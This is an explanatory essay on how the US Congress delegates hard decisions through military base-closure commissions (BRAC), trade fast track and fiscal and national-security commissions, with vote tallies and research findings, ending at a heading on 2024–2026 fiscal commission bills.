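Neither house ever passed a resolution to reject a list, so no president had to veto one. The two houses never both voted on the same list, because a defeat in one house was enough for the list to stand. Still, the share of voting representatives who voted to reject the list rose from 10 per cent in 1989 to 21 per cent in 2005.

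Some of those votes were protests. Frank Tejeda, who represented San Antonio and sponsored the 1995 resolution, told the House that his speech was probably a kind of "primal scream". In 2005 Randy Forbes of Virginia backed disapproval even though his district stood to gain almost 7,000 military positions. He wrote that he objected to the process but would have voted the other way if his vote could have stopped closures that military leaders thought necessary. The tallies may therefore overstate how many members wanted to keep the bases open.

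### Whether politics still chose the bases

The best evidence that the process reduced political bias comes from comparing two lists by the same secretary of defense, Dick Cheney. In January 1990 he proposed closures without a commission. Kriner and Reeves (2015), in *Presidential Particularism in Disaster Declarations and Military Base Closures*, found that this list was more likely to include bases in districts represented by Democrats and in states that were not closely contested in presidential elections. In April 1991 Cheney drew up another list, for a commission and under published criteria. Kriner and Reeves found no such bias in that list in their book *The Particularistic President*.

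The new process is a plausible explanation, since the president was the same and the lists were only 15 months apart. But Democrats had attacked the first list as partisan, so Cheney also had reason to avoid a second fight whatever the procedure. The complaints continued. Representative Patricia Schroeder pointed out that 19 of the 21 major bases due to close in 1991 were in Democratic districts. However, most military bases were in Democratic districts to begin with, so a fair list would also have hit Democrats harder.

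*The impact of political factors on military base closures* (Beaulier, Hall and Lynch, 2011) found no evidence of political influence in the 2005 round. This is reassuring, but one round contains so few major closures that a statistical test could easily miss a modest bias.

Evidence from the earlier rounds is less clear. Schwalbe cites a study of the 1991 and 1993 rounds by Marcia Whicker and Nicholas Giannatasio, who tested several measures of the power and ideology of each state's members of Congress. Only the number of seats they held on the House Armed Services, Appropriations and Budget committees was significantly related to closures. This could reflect the members' influence, or the fact that members from states with many bases have more reason to seek those seats.

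Politics inside the Pentagon may also have affected the closures. According to Dave Sorenson, a professor at the Air War College whose account Schwalbe reports, the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force agreed to make cuts at similar rates and take turns bearing the largest share. The Air Force lost the most bases in 1991, the Navy in 1993 and the Army in 1995. If Sorenson is right, the criteria helped determine which bases each service gave up, but the agreement affected how many it gave up and when.

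### Which part did the work

Mayer first set out his explanation of BRAC's success in a 1995 article and restated it in *The Limits of Delegation*. He argues that members of Congress could agree on a procedure because they did not yet know who would lose from it. He compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. Members with a base on the list would want to back out once it was published, so the law made that very difficult.

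Members were less uncertain about which bases would close than this suggests. Congress passed the 1990 law ten months after Cheney had published a list of bases he wanted to close, so many members could guess whether theirs was in danger. Uncertainty was also not enough on its own, and members seem to have needed to trust whoever drew up the list as well. Congress refused the Pentagon's requests for more rounds in 1997, 1998 and 1999, when nobody knew which bases would be on the next list. Mayer blames this partly on Clinton's handling of McClellan and Kelly, which had destroyed members' trust that the process would be impartial. He adds that the easiest closures were over and that the budget deficit had turned into an expected surplus.

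Many supporters thought the default was essential. When members proposed requiring Congress to approve the first commission's list, the Heritage Foundation's *The Army Base Closings Bill* warned that this and other changes would cut the chance of closing even one base to "near zero". That looks too pessimistic, because every disapproval resolution lost by almost four to one or more, so the lists could probably have won a majority in the house that voted. But approval would also have required a majority in the other house, and without special rules 41 senators could have blocked a vote. Some members might also have found it harder to vote for closures than to vote against stopping them.

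The 1977 law had not required Congress to approve closures either, so the default was also less new than it looks. But Congress could keep a single base open, usually by adding a ban on its closure to a spending bill. Schlossberg writes that the Pentagon did not fight these bans, because it feared that Congress would retaliate against its weapons programmes or staffing. Mayer gives the example of a dairy farm that the Naval Academy had set up in 1911 after contaminated milk caused an outbreak of typhoid. After the Navy announced in 1965 that it would close the farm, Congress passed a law forbidding the closure and did not lift the ban until 1998.

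The package made this kind of rescue much harder. Other members lose almost nothing by sparing one dairy farm, but rejecting a BRAC list meant giving up all the savings on it. Most members also had no major base at stake. Schwalbe counts 24 districts that were due to lose one in the 1991 round. Even if all 24 had voted together, they would have needed 194 more votes for a majority of the full House. The Army built Fort Douglas in Utah in 1862 to protect telegraph and stagecoach routes, and by the 1980s much of what remained stood in the middle of a university campus. Utah's members of Congress saved the fort when the Carter administration tried to close it alone, but they could not save it once it was part of the 1988 list.

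Even members whose bases were on the list split their votes. The table gives Schwalbe's figures for the share of representatives who voted to reject the list.

| Vote | Major base on the list | No major base on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 37.5% | 9.1% |
| 1991 | 41.7% | 12.5% |
| 1995 | 38.1% | 16.9% |

Losing a base made a member much more likely to oppose the list, but most members who lost one still voted for it. They were also too few to make up much of the opposition. In 1991, 10 of the 24 members who lost a base (41.7 per cent) voted for disapproval, as did 50 others. The figures leave out smaller bases, so some of those 50 may have lost one too.

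BRAC also removed the legal delays that had stopped closures after 1977. The Pentagon no longer had to complete a full environmental review before deciding to close a base, and in 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that communities could not go to court to challenge the president's approval of a list. These legal changes were probably as important as any change Congress made to its own voting rules.

In 1990 Cheney asked Congress to repeat the 1988 procedure without the commission, so that the Pentagon could choose the bases itself. The Senate agreed, but the House voted the proposal down by a wide margin, even though it kept the quick decision on a single package of closures. Later that year both houses accepted a slower procedure with an independent commission. The commission and its criteria may have mattered most at this stage, by persuading members to give up the power to protect their own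 bases.

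## Trade fast track: a guaranteed vote on a negotiated agreement

Unlike the base-closure list, a trade agreement needs the consent of at least one foreign government, which may not accept a version that Congress has changed. Congress created the fast-track procedure in the Trade Act of 1974 to deal with this problem, and renamed the procedure trade promotion authority (TPA) in 2002.

### Why negotiators hold back their last concession

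The US constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs and regulate foreign trade, but the president negotiates with other countries. So from 1934 Congress approved tariff cuts in advance, letting the president agree to and proclaim any cut up to a set limit, at first half the existing rate. Advance approval did not work for barriers such as safety standards and customs procedures, because removing them could mean rewriting US laws in ways Congress could not specify beforehand.

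In the Kennedy Round, a set of worldwide trade talks held from 1963 to 1967, governments agreed on tariff cuts, on how customs officers should value imports, and on how countries should respond to goods sold abroad at unfairly low prices (Fergusson 2015, *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA) and the Role of Congress in Trade Policy*). The last two required changes in US law or regulations. Congress had passed a resolution in 1966 telling the Johnson administration not to make such commitments. The administration made them anyway, and Congress refused to carry them out.

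When the Nixon administration wanted authority for another round, the Senate Finance Committee reported that trading partners were unwilling to negotiate without some assurance of a vote within a definite time. They might also worry about amendments, as an example shows. Suppose the easy parts of an agreement are worth 8 to the United States and 8 to its partner. The partner could also open its beef market, and the United States its sugar market. For each of these concessions, the country making it loses 6 and the other gains 10, so an agreement that includes both leaves each country 12 ahead.

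If Congress can amend the agreement after the partner has signed, it can strike out the sugar provision. The United States would then gain 18 and the partner only 2, but the partner might accept this because 2 is better than no agreement. A partner that expects this will keep its beef market closed, and both countries will settle for 8. Congress therefore does better if it gives up the power to amend, because the partner can then open its beef market without risking the loss of the sugar provision.

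Congress also has a domestic reason to ban amendments. Beth (2016), in *Implementing Bills for Trade Agreements*, points out that Congress has never found an effective way to make its two houses agree on one version of a bill by a deadline. If either house could amend a trade bill, the two might pass different versions on schedule and enact neither.

### From the first notice to the final vote

In return for giving up amendments, Congress demanded influence over the negotiations. The fast-track laws list objectives that an agreement must advance, such as lower barriers to farm exports and better enforcement of labour laws. Under the 2015 version, the president must notify Congress 90 days before starting talks. During the talks, the president must consult congressional committees, chiefly House Ways and Means and Senate Finance, which handle tariffs and taxes. The president must notify Congress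 again 90 days before signing an agreement and publish the text at least 60 days before signing.

After signing, the president sends Congress a bill that makes the necessary changes to US law. The bill may contain only provisions that are "strictly necessary or appropriate" to carry out the agreement, which limits the president's ability to slip other proposals into a text that nobody can amend. Congress then follows these steps:

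1. The party leaders in each house introduce the bill, whether or not they support it.
2. The committees have 45 days of session to report it. If they do nothing, it leaves them automatically. The Senate committees can get extra time to consider the House's bill, because tax and tariff legislation must start in the House.
3. Each house is supposed to vote within the next 15 days of session. Any representative can move to take up the bill, and senators cannot filibuster the motion to do so.
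4. Debate lasts no more than 20 hours, and a simple majority decides.

The timetable allows at most 90 days of session in all, but the law does not say what happens if a house never votes to take up the bill. According to Beth, the two houses have usually replaced parts of the timetable with their own terms for each bill but have generally kept the ban on amendments. They seem to have found the ban harder to give up than the deadlines.

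Congress can also withdraw the procedure. Both houses can pass resolutions declaring that the president failed to consult them properly, and since 2015 either house has been able to deny fast track in its own chamber for the same reason. A house can instead change its rules, as the House did in 2008 when it suspended the timetable for an agreement with Colombia.

### Votes on agreements and votes on the procedure

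The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority* (2024) lists the final votes since 1974. The table gives the most important ones, with votes in favour first.

| Year | Measure | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Creation of fast track | 323–36 | 72–4 |
| 1979 | Tokyo Round agreements | 395–7 | 90–4 |
| 1988 | Renewal of fast track | 376–45 | 85–11 |
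| 1993 | North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) | 234–200 | 61–38 |
| 1994 | Uruguay Round agreements, which created the World Trade Organization | 288–146 | 76–24 |
| 1998 | Renewal of fast track | 180–243 | No vote |
| 2002 | Renewal as TPA | 215–212 | 64–34 |
| 2005 | Agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic | 217–215 | 55–45 |
| 2011 | Agreement with South Korea | 278–151 | 83–15 |
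| 2015 | Renewal of TPA | 218–208 | 60–38 |
| 2019–20 | US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) | 385–41 | 89–10 |

The rules for handling trade bills have no expiry date, but Congress lets presidents use them only for agreements signed within a set period. NAFTA needed an extension of that period. The 1988 law covered agreements signed before June 1991, with two more years if the president asked and neither house objected. President George H. W. Bush asked, and an attempt in the House to block the extension failed by 192 to 231. The same day, the House voted 329 to 85 for a resolution emphasising that Congress could suspend fast track if the administration did not protect workers, industries and the environment.

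The authority lapsed in April 1994. House leaders withdrew a renewal bill in 1997 because it lacked support, and the House voted one down in 1998. Fergusson explains that President Clinton and the Republican leaders both wanted fast track but disagreed about its labour and environmental objectives. Republicans wanted narrower objectives than Clinton and many Democrats did. No major agreement was waiting for a vote, so supporters of fast track had little to lose by holding out for the objectives they wanted.

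A bill that creates or renews fast track goes through Congress as an ordinary bill, so the ban on amendments does not protect it. Fast track prevents agreements from being amended piece by piece, but it moves some of the argument to the vote on renewal, when members must debate trade in general before they know what any particular agreement will contain.

### The linked votes of June 2015

In May 2015 the Senate passed a bill that combined the renewal of TPA with an extension of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lose their jobs because of foreign trade. The aid was meant to hold a coalition together by making the trade authority easier for some Democrats to accept. Opponents of the renewal nearly stopped it by voting against the aid, even though many of them wanted it.

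The House voted separately on the bill's two parts under a procedure called division of the question, but the bill would pass only if both parts did. On 12 June the House rejected the worker aid by 126 to 302. Many Democrats who normally supported the aid voted against it to stop the trade authority. The House then approved the trade authority by 219 to 211, but the bill failed because the aid had been rejected.

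This was strategic voting, like faction A's vote against its own favourite amendment in the earlier example, but here the aim was to kill the bill. It worked because the House voted on the parts of the package separately, and rejecting one part defeated the rest. In a single vote on both parts, opponents of the trade authority could still have voted no, but they could not have used the defeat of the aid to block the authority when a majority supported it.

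House leaders responded by removing the link. On 18 June the House voted 218 to 208 to approve the trade authority without the worker aid, as an amendment to an unrelated bill. The Senate agreed six days later by 60 to 38. The authority had majority support throughout, and the tactic delayed it by less than two weeks. The delay could have been longer if the authority had needed the aid to pass.

The main agreement Congress had in mind, the Trans-Pacific Partnership, never reached a vote. The United States and 11 other Pacific countries signed it in February 2016, but President Obama did not submit a bill to carry it out. In January 2017 the Trump administration told the other countries that the United States would not ratify it. Fast track guarantees a vote only after the president sends the bill, and the law sets no deadline for sending it. This lets a president avoid a likely defeat, but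 a foreign government can make its last concession and still get no vote.

### Amendments before the ban applies

Members of Congress have found ways to change a trade bill before the president formally submits it, after which it can no longer be amended. In a "mock markup", the Ways and Means and Finance committees debate a draft of the bill, vote on amendments and send the president the version they want. They have sometimes also held a mock conference to settle their differences. Beth traces the practice to the Tokyo Round in the 1970s, although none of the fast-track laws mentions it.

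The president can ignore the committees' version, but the committees control whether most resolutions denying fast track reach the floor. In 2015 Ways and Means wrote that it expected the administration to make no changes beyond those the committees recommended. The arrangement resembles the one Britz and Gersbach suggest, in which a small committee works under an open rule before the full legislature votes under a closed one. However, the governments have usually signed the agreement by this stage, so it is easier for the committees to change how the United States carries it out than to change what it requires.

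The committees' influence has varied. According to Fergusson, the George W. Bush administration tried to accommodate many of their changes to the Central American agreement, and made concessions to sugar, textile and labour interests to win votes. A year later, it rejected an amendment on the agreement with Oman that the Senate Finance Committee had supported unanimously, arguing that the amendment was not "necessary or appropriate". The Oman bill still passed, by 221 to 205 in the House and 62 to 32 in the Senate. Congressional staff told the Government Accountability Office that consultations between 2002 and 2007 were frequent, but often felt more like briefings and left too little time to influence the negotiations.

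Presidents may also anticipate what members want. In a working paper, the political scientist Eric Thai argues that presidents negotiate slower tariff cuts for industries represented by legislators near the middle, whose votes decide the outcome. Favours can therefore enter the agreement during negotiations, even though nobody can add them on the floor.

House Democrats went further with USMCA, the agreement that replaced NAFTA. The three governments signed it in November 2018, shortly before Democrats took control of the House. The Trump administration needed their votes, and in 2019 Democrats used that leverage to reopen the agreement itself. They won a faster way to handle complaints about workers' rights at individual factories and a rule that stopped governments from blocking dispute panels. They also removed a guarantee of ten years' market protection for biologic drugs, which are medicines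 made from living cells.

The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress held no mock markup on the revised agreement and did not receive the new text before members introduced the bill. The House passed it by 385 to 41, a much larger majority than NAFTA received. The concessions probably helped, but the choice may also have been easier because members were replacing an existing agreement.

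Congress had also obtained changes to signed agreements with Peru and South Korea. A ban on amendments therefore doesn't guarantee foreign governments that the terms are final once they sign, but it does prevent Congress from changing the terms without going back to those governments. In the earlier example, the partner would have a chance to demand something in return for sugar before the vote.

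### Whether fast track changed the results

The Kennedy and Tokyo rounds both produced agreements on barriers other than tariffs. Congress refused to carry out the Kennedy round agreements but approved the Tokyo round agreements almost unanimously under fast track. This comparison favours fast track, but the 1974 law also gave Congress more notice, more consultation and more members advising the negotiators. The effect of banning amendments therefore can't be separated from the effect of involving Congress earlier.

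The Senate votes suggest that protection from a filibuster was seldom decisive. Of the agreements Congress approved under fast track, only the Central American one received fewer than 60 votes in the Senate. Its 45 opponents could have blocked it under ordinary rules. The other agreements had enough support to end a filibuster, though amendments might have reduced that support.

*Fast Track Authority and International Trade Negotiations* (Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi, 2008) examines how members of Congress voted on fast track itself between 1974 and 2002. In its model, industries are unevenly spread across districts, and legislators choose whether to keep the power to amend trade agreements. The model predicts that a legislator's vote depends on the trade interests of both their own district and the majority in Congress. For example, a member whose district depends on exports has more reason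 to give up amendments if other members would use them to protect industries from imports.

The votes strongly supported these predictions. This is evidence that members expected the ban to affect trade agreements, since otherwise the majority's interests should not have influenced their votes in this way. It is only indirect evidence that the ban did affect the agreements.

Lael Brainard and Hal Shapiro, two former Clinton White House officials, were more sceptical. In *Fast Track Trade Promotion Authority* (2001), they argued that fast track's power came from a political agreement between Congress and the president, since the legal guarantees were easy to withdraw. Presidents had used it only five times in 20 years. Since 1999 Congress had passed six trade laws without it, including one for an agreement with Jordan that was nearly identical to an earlier fast-track agreement with Israel.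 Nobody tried to amend the Jordan bill. Chile, Singapore and Australia had also shown they were willing to negotiate without fast track.

On this view, Congress grants fast track when it already wants an agreement. The history fits this fairly well. The House approved the Uruguay Round by a wide margin in 1994, then refused to renew fast track four years later, when there was no agreement to vote on. Congress has eventually approved every agreement that presidents submitted under fast track, but this success rate is misleading because presidents could hold back agreements that looked likely to fail.

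Still, Jordan was an easy case, and both houses approved its agreement by voice vote. Brainard and Shapiro themselves thought fast track was essential for agreements that involved many partners and required extensive changes to US law. In such cases, a change that satisfies one industry can upset a bargain among dozens of governments. Fast track probably did little to create support for trade, but it helped presidents turn existing support into agreements that other countries would accept.

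### Trade deals since the authority expired

The 2015 authority expired on 1 July 2021, and President Biden never asked Congress to renew it. His administration pursued narrower agreements it could make without fast track, such as a 2023 agreement with Japan on critical minerals. Congress approved a 2023 agreement with Taiwan after the fact and set conditions for later talks, partly because members objected to being left out.

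Presidents could already make some deals without a vote. The 2015 law that renewed fast track let them make limited tariff cuts by proclamation, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Address Tariff Barriers in Trade Agreements* (2025) explains. President Trump used this power for agreements with Japan in 2019 and the European Union in 2020. The power also expired in 2021.

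In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on nearly all trading partners under an emergency-powers law, then offered lower rates to countries that made deals. Manak writes in *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals* that these deals "exclude any role for Congress". By its own terms, the first deal, with the United Kingdom, is not legally binding, and either side can end it at any time. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, the US trade representative had counted nine full agreements and nine preliminary ones by spring 2026.

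These deals were quicker to make but less secure. On 19 February 2026 Indonesia signed an agreement that capped the new US tariff on its goods at 19 per cent and committed it to buying $33 billion of American goods. The next day, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law did not allow the president to impose tariffs. Trump replaced the emergency tariffs with a 10 per cent tariff on most imports, under a law that limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them. Indonesia had therefore negotiated a maximum rate higher than countries without a deal now faced. A vote in Congress could have given the agreed rates a firmer legal basis, since the Court held that the power to impose tariffs belongs to Congress.

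Congress also lost influence when fast track lapsed, because it had guaranteed a vote in exchange for the president following its negotiating objectives and consultation rules. LeClercq (2026), in *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy*, argues that Congress gave up its main say over trade negotiations and that rushed deals with unrealistic commitments followed. LeClercq worked on labour issues for the US trade representative during Trump's first term. A president who can impose tariffs and negotiate over them alone has less reason to accept Congress's conditions in return for a guaranteed vote.

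The Congressional Trade Powers Reform Act of 2026 would remove or restrict the president's tariff powers and make clear that binding trade agreements need Congress's approval. According to a Senate Finance Committee summary, the president would have to submit proposed tariffs to a new joint committee of Congress, which could recommend that Congress vote on them.

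## Why legislators hand decisions to commissions, and which commissions' plans become law

Members of Congress gave up some of their power over base closures and trade agreements. One likely reason is that voters can punish legislators for a painful decision even when it is a good one, and handing the decision to someone else can reduce the blame. But a commission may propose things its creators dislike, and most commissions cannot force Congress to vote on their plans.

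### How a commission shifts blame

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians try harder to avoid blame than to win credit, because voters have a "negativity bias" and react more strongly to losses than to gains. Suppose a pension reform brings a district gains worth 8 and losses worth 5. If voters feel losses twice as strongly as gains, the losses will feel like 10, and their representative will lose support by voting for the reform even though it leaves the district better off.

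The bias may be weaker in elections than this suggests. Where governments have both cut and expanded welfare benefits, their popularity has fallen after cuts and risen after expansions by about the same amount. A government may therefore be able to offset a cut by adding a benefit, which is another reason to put unpopular measures in a package.

The political scientist Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that voters can hold a legislator responsible for a loss only if they notice it, connect it to a government action and can see what the legislator did to bring that action about. A commission makes the legislator's role harder to see because outsiders write the plan, and legislators who vote for it can say that they disliked the painful parts but could not remove them. BRAC obscured that role further because bases closed without any legislator having to vote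 for the closures.

Delegating a decision can also reduce the credit legislators receive, a trade-off that another political scientist, Morris Fiorina, analysed in 1982. In the pension example, the representative who votes openly for the reform loses 2 points of support. If a commission writes the reform and voters attribute half of the gains and half of the losses to the representative, the result is 4 − 5, a loss of 1, which is better than an open vote but worse than doing nothing. The representative gains support overall only if the commission reduces blame by a larger proportion than credit. If voters attribute half of the gains but only a quarter of the losses to the representative, the result is 4 − 2.5, a gain of 1.5.

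Legislators can also face blame for creating the commission. In January 2024 three Democrats on the House Budget Committee voted for a bill to set up a fiscal commission that would propose ways to control the national debt. *Shame*, an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams, named all three and described the bill as a backdoor attack on Social Security, the federal pension and disability programme.

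### The commission the Senate refused to create

In January 2010, Congress came close to guaranteeing a vote on a fiscal commission's plan. Kent Conrad, the Democratic chair of the Senate Budget Committee, and Judd Gregg, its senior Republican, proposed a task force of eight Democrats and eight Republicans from Congress and two members of the administration. Both houses would have had to vote on its plan without amendments, though passing it would have taken more than a simple majority in each. In a speech in the Congressional Record, one of the sponsors defended the ban on amendments by saying that senators offer them "for the purposes of giving political cover". Senators can vote for a painless alternative that is certain to lose, then tell voters they tried to solve the problem.

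The proposal failed despite a majority of 53 to 46 because an earlier agreement required 60 votes, as the Senate Budget Committee's *Senator Gregg* (2010) records. Seven Republicans who had co-sponsored the bill voted against it, and according to PolitiFact, their votes would have been exactly enough to pass it. The offices of two of them, John McCain and Sam Brownback, told Time that the senators feared the commission would call for higher taxes (*Fiscal Responsibility and American Democracy Like Oil and Water*, 2010).

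Other senators worried about benefits, and on the same day the Senate adopted an amendment by the Democrat Max Baucus that barred Congress from using the special rules to change Social Security. Members who voted for a base-closure commission could hope it would spare their own district, but a serious deficit-reduction plan was almost certain to raise taxes or cut benefits, so each party could predict what it would dislike. Party strategy probably mattered too, since the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, had also reversed his position.

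President Obama then set up a similar commission by executive order, known as Simpson-Bowles after its chairs, the Republican Alan Simpson and the Democrat Erskine Bowles. Gregg had warned that an executive order was no substitute for a law, because only a law could guarantee an up-or-down vote. Twelve of the commission's 18 members were serving in Congress, and a plan needed the approval of 14 members to go forward.

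The plan combined tax increases with spending cuts, including changes to Social Security and health programmes. In December 2010 it won 11 votes, three short of the number it needed. According to Brookings' *When and why does Congress create fiscal commissions?*, forecasts at the time showed the plan stabilising the debt at 60 per cent of national income by 2023. Paul Ryan, a leading House Republican on budget policy, voted against it, and the White House gave it only weak support. A guaranteed vote in Congress would not have helped, because the commission itself did not approve the plan.

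### The deal outside the Greenspan commission

Supporters of fiscal commissions often point to the one that rescued Social Security in 1983. In May 1981 the Reagan administration proposed cuts that included lower benefits for early retirees. The Senate responded by voting 96–0 for a resolution against unfair cuts to their benefits, according to the advocacy group Social Security Works' *Short Summary of Greenspan Commission Statement* (2023). In September Reagan announced a 15-member commission, which the economist Alan Greenspan would chair. Its report was due at the end of 1982, "conveniently after the Congressional elections", as the Tax Policy Center's *Myth and Reality of the Safety Net* puts it.

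The commissioners agreed on how much money Social Security needed but not on where to find it. Democratic leaders' appointees mainly wanted to bring tax increases forward, while the others mainly wanted to reduce benefits. Robert Ball, a former head of Social Security, represented the Democratic Speaker, Tip O'Neill. Ball's *Restoring Financial Stability to Social Security* describes how nine people negotiated a deal outside the commission's meetings in the first two weeks of January 1983. Five were commissioners and four were senior White House staff, including Reagan's chief of staff, James Baker.

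The political scientist Philip Wallach, quoted by Claremont McKenna College, argues that the small group could keep its talks secret and leave out hardliners on both sides. But the negotiators needed some of those hardliners to accept the result. On 15 January Ball spent the afternoon on the phone with O'Neill's staff, the union leader Lane Kirkland and Claude Pepper, a congressman known for defending the elderly. That evening the full commission approved the deal by 12 votes to 3, an hour or two before its authority expired. Reagan and O'Neill endorsed it at once.

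The deal brought forward some payroll tax increases, delayed a cost-of-living increase by six months and made better-off pensioners pay tax on half their benefits. Congress had not promised to vote on it or to leave it unamended. In Altman, Bernstein and colleagues' *Statement of Staff to the 1981-83 National Commission on Social Security Reform* (2009), former staff stress that Congress held hearings and considered amendments as usual. The only major change was Representative Jake Pickle's House floor amendment to raise the retirement age, which the commission had not recommended. Reagan signed the law in April.

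The main pension fund could have run out of money as early as August 1983, according to the Social Security Administration's *National Commission on Social Security Reform*. Social Security cannot pay benefits that its funds do not cover, so if Congress had done nothing, pensioners would have received late or smaller payments. Both parties therefore had reason to fear this outcome, even though nobody had designed it to make them agree. The commission may have helped less by writing the plan than by providing agreed figures and a bipartisan label for a deal between Reagan and O'Neill.

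### Two commissions after 2001

Congress created the 9/11 Commission in 2002 to investigate the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. None of its ten members, five from each party, held elected office at the time. In July 2004 they unanimously proposed a director of national intelligence, who would oversee the country's intelligence agencies, and a national centre for counterterrorism. President George W. Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees at first opposed these changes. Strong public support overcame their resistance, and Congress created the post and the centre that year, as the political scientist Jordan Tama recounts in The Wilson Quarterly's *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011).

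The commissioners had no guaranteed vote, so they campaigned for their plan and continued with private money after the commission closed. Congress still weakened it. The Defense Department complained that a strong intelligence director might neglect military operations, and legislators removed much of the director's proposed power over budgets and staff. A ban on amendments might have protected the original plan, or it might have led the department's allies to vote against the whole bill.

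The veterans' facilities commission had much stronger legal protection. Under a 2018 law, the Department of Veterans Affairs would list the hospitals and clinics it wanted to open, move, change or close. Nine commissioners would review the list and report to the president, who could end the process or send the plan to Congress. As under BRAC, the Senate first had to confirm the commissioners.

By June 2022 the department had published its list, which included the closure of dozens of medical centres, and the Senate had not confirmed any commissioners. In the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee's *Tester, Manchin, Rounds, Colleagues Statement on Bipartisan Opposition*, seven Democratic and five Republican senators then announced that they would not let the process go ahead. They argued that the list would harm veterans in rural and urban areas. Twelve senators are far from a majority, but one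 of them, Jon Tester, chaired the committee.

The two New Mexico senators in the group told voters, in the title of a statement from Senator Martin Heinrich's office, that their state's clinics were "no longer in jeopardy". Blocking the commission therefore won them local credit without their having to vote against a national plan. Mike Bost, the senior Republican on the House veterans' committee, accused the senators of refusing to do their legal duty. The law protected the plan from Congress only after the commission had finished its work, but senators had to confirm the commissioners before then, when they already knew which facilities were at risk.

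The table compares the four commissions.

| | Greenspan | 9/11 | Simpson-Bowles | Veterans' facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 15, nine of them politicians | 10, none in elected office | 18, including 12 members of Congress | 9 planned |
| Votes needed | Majority | Majority | 14 of 18 | Never voted |
| Guaranteed vote in Congress | No | No | No | Yes, if the president approved the plan |
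| Deadline | January 1983 | July 2004 | December 2010 | President's approval by 30 March 2023 |
| Default | Benefits cut or delayed once the fund ran out | No change | No change | Process ends |
| Result | Law in 1983, with one major addition | Law in 2004, weaker than proposed | 11 votes, so the plan did not advance | Commission never formed |

### Tama's study of 51 commissions

Four well-known cases may not be typical. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2021), critics complain that commissions are expensive and that Congress mostly ignores their advice. Tama (2011), in *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, tested that view on all 51 commissions that reported on US national security between 1981 and 2006, counting only temporary advisory bodies with at least one member from outside government.

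Tama measured the commissions' influence partly by whether the government adopted their main proposals, fully or partly, within two years. Tama also asked people who had served on the commissions or worked on the same issues in government to rate each commission's effect on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). The study used 209 interviews. The median commission scored 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

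Commissions tended to have more influence if they began after a crisis, had a narrow task, or were created by the executive branch, since those could usually start work sooner. Tama's case studies suggest that unanimous reports and a determined campaign afterwards also help. The 9/11 Commission was influential even though it had a broad task and Congress created it, so the other advantages can apparently make up for the lack of these two.

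Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, praised the study but questioned its measures. Some scores were based on only two interviews, and the median was six. One reviewer, Loch Johnson, had worked for a commission on intelligence that scored 2.78. A later commission on terrorism scored 3.08, even though the government had adopted none of its main proposals after a year and a half. Johnson thought the intelligence commission had achieved more, through changes inside the agencies that outsiders seldom noticed. Tama replied that the officials interviewed would have known about such changes.

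The study also counts a proposal as a success when the government adopts it, whether or not it works. Another scholar, Amy Zegart, looked at 12 intelligence and counterterrorism reviews from 1991 to 2001 and found that agencies had carried out few of the recommendations. Tama points out that Zegart used a stricter test and studied a period without a major crisis.

A report can also become influential long after publication. In January 2001 a commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of a direct attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency. The Bush administration largely ignored the report. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman drafted a bill based on the commission's main proposal, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. A congressional aide told Tama that the department would not exist without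 the commission.

### Which explanation fits

A crisis helps explain why the Greenspan and 9/11 commissions succeeded, but it does not guarantee success. Before the 9/11 Commission, the two congressional intelligence committees ran a joint inquiry into the same attacks. Some members published harsh dissents, and the inquiry's proposals attracted little public support. The 9/11 Commission was unanimous and campaigned harder, which may explain the difference. It also reported a few months before a presidential election, when politicians had more reason to respond.

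Unanimity probably helps, but it cannot explain much on its own. More than two-thirds of the commissions in Tama's study were unanimous, so several unanimous ones must have scored below the median. The Greenspan commission split 12 to 3 and still succeeded, because the people who could have stopped the bill had already agreed. A narrow task did not separate success from failure in the four cases either, since the veterans' commission had one and failed, while the 9/11 Commission succeeded without one.

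Agreement among leaders is the explanation that best fits the fiscal cases. Reagan and O'Neill backed the 1983 deal, and no comparable pair backed Simpson-Bowles. But this explanation is partly circular, since a bill rarely becomes law without the support of the president and congressional leaders. The timing of their agreement is more informative. In 1983 leaders agreed before the commission voted, while in 2004 the commission helped change leaders' minds.

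In these four cases, a guaranteed vote was neither necessary nor sufficient for a plan to become law. Altman and colleagues argue that such procedures suit base closures, where local and national interests conflict. Social Security has beneficiaries and taxpayers in every district, so members disagree mainly about principles, and a ban on amendments does not settle that disagreement. This probably explains why procedure mattered more for BRAC than for the Greenspan commission. Procedure can fail even on local closures if members can easily stop it early, as they did with the veterans' commission.

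Selection bias makes all these comparisons less reliable, because leaders do not create commissions at random. Suppose Congress would pass major reforms after six crises in ten and in one quiet period in ten, whether or not anyone appointed a commission. Reform would then follow commissions created in a crisis six times as often as other commissions, although the commissions caused none of it. Tama's case studies partly answer this objection, since the intelligence agencies had no major overhaul until after the commission reported, nearly three years after the attacks.

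Bias can also make commissions look less effective than they are, because Congress often gives them the problems it finds hardest, and a low success rate might reflect those problems more than the commissions. Tama included every national security commission in the period, not just the famous successes. But these commissions seldom proposed changes to people's taxes or pensions, and all of them were advisory, so the study cannot show how much a guaranteed vote would have helped. Studying only commissions with a guaranteed vote would create a different bias, because Congress is more likely to grant one when a majority already wants a result. The 2010 task force was never created, so it had no plan that could count as a failure.

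### The fiscal commission bills of 2024 to 2026

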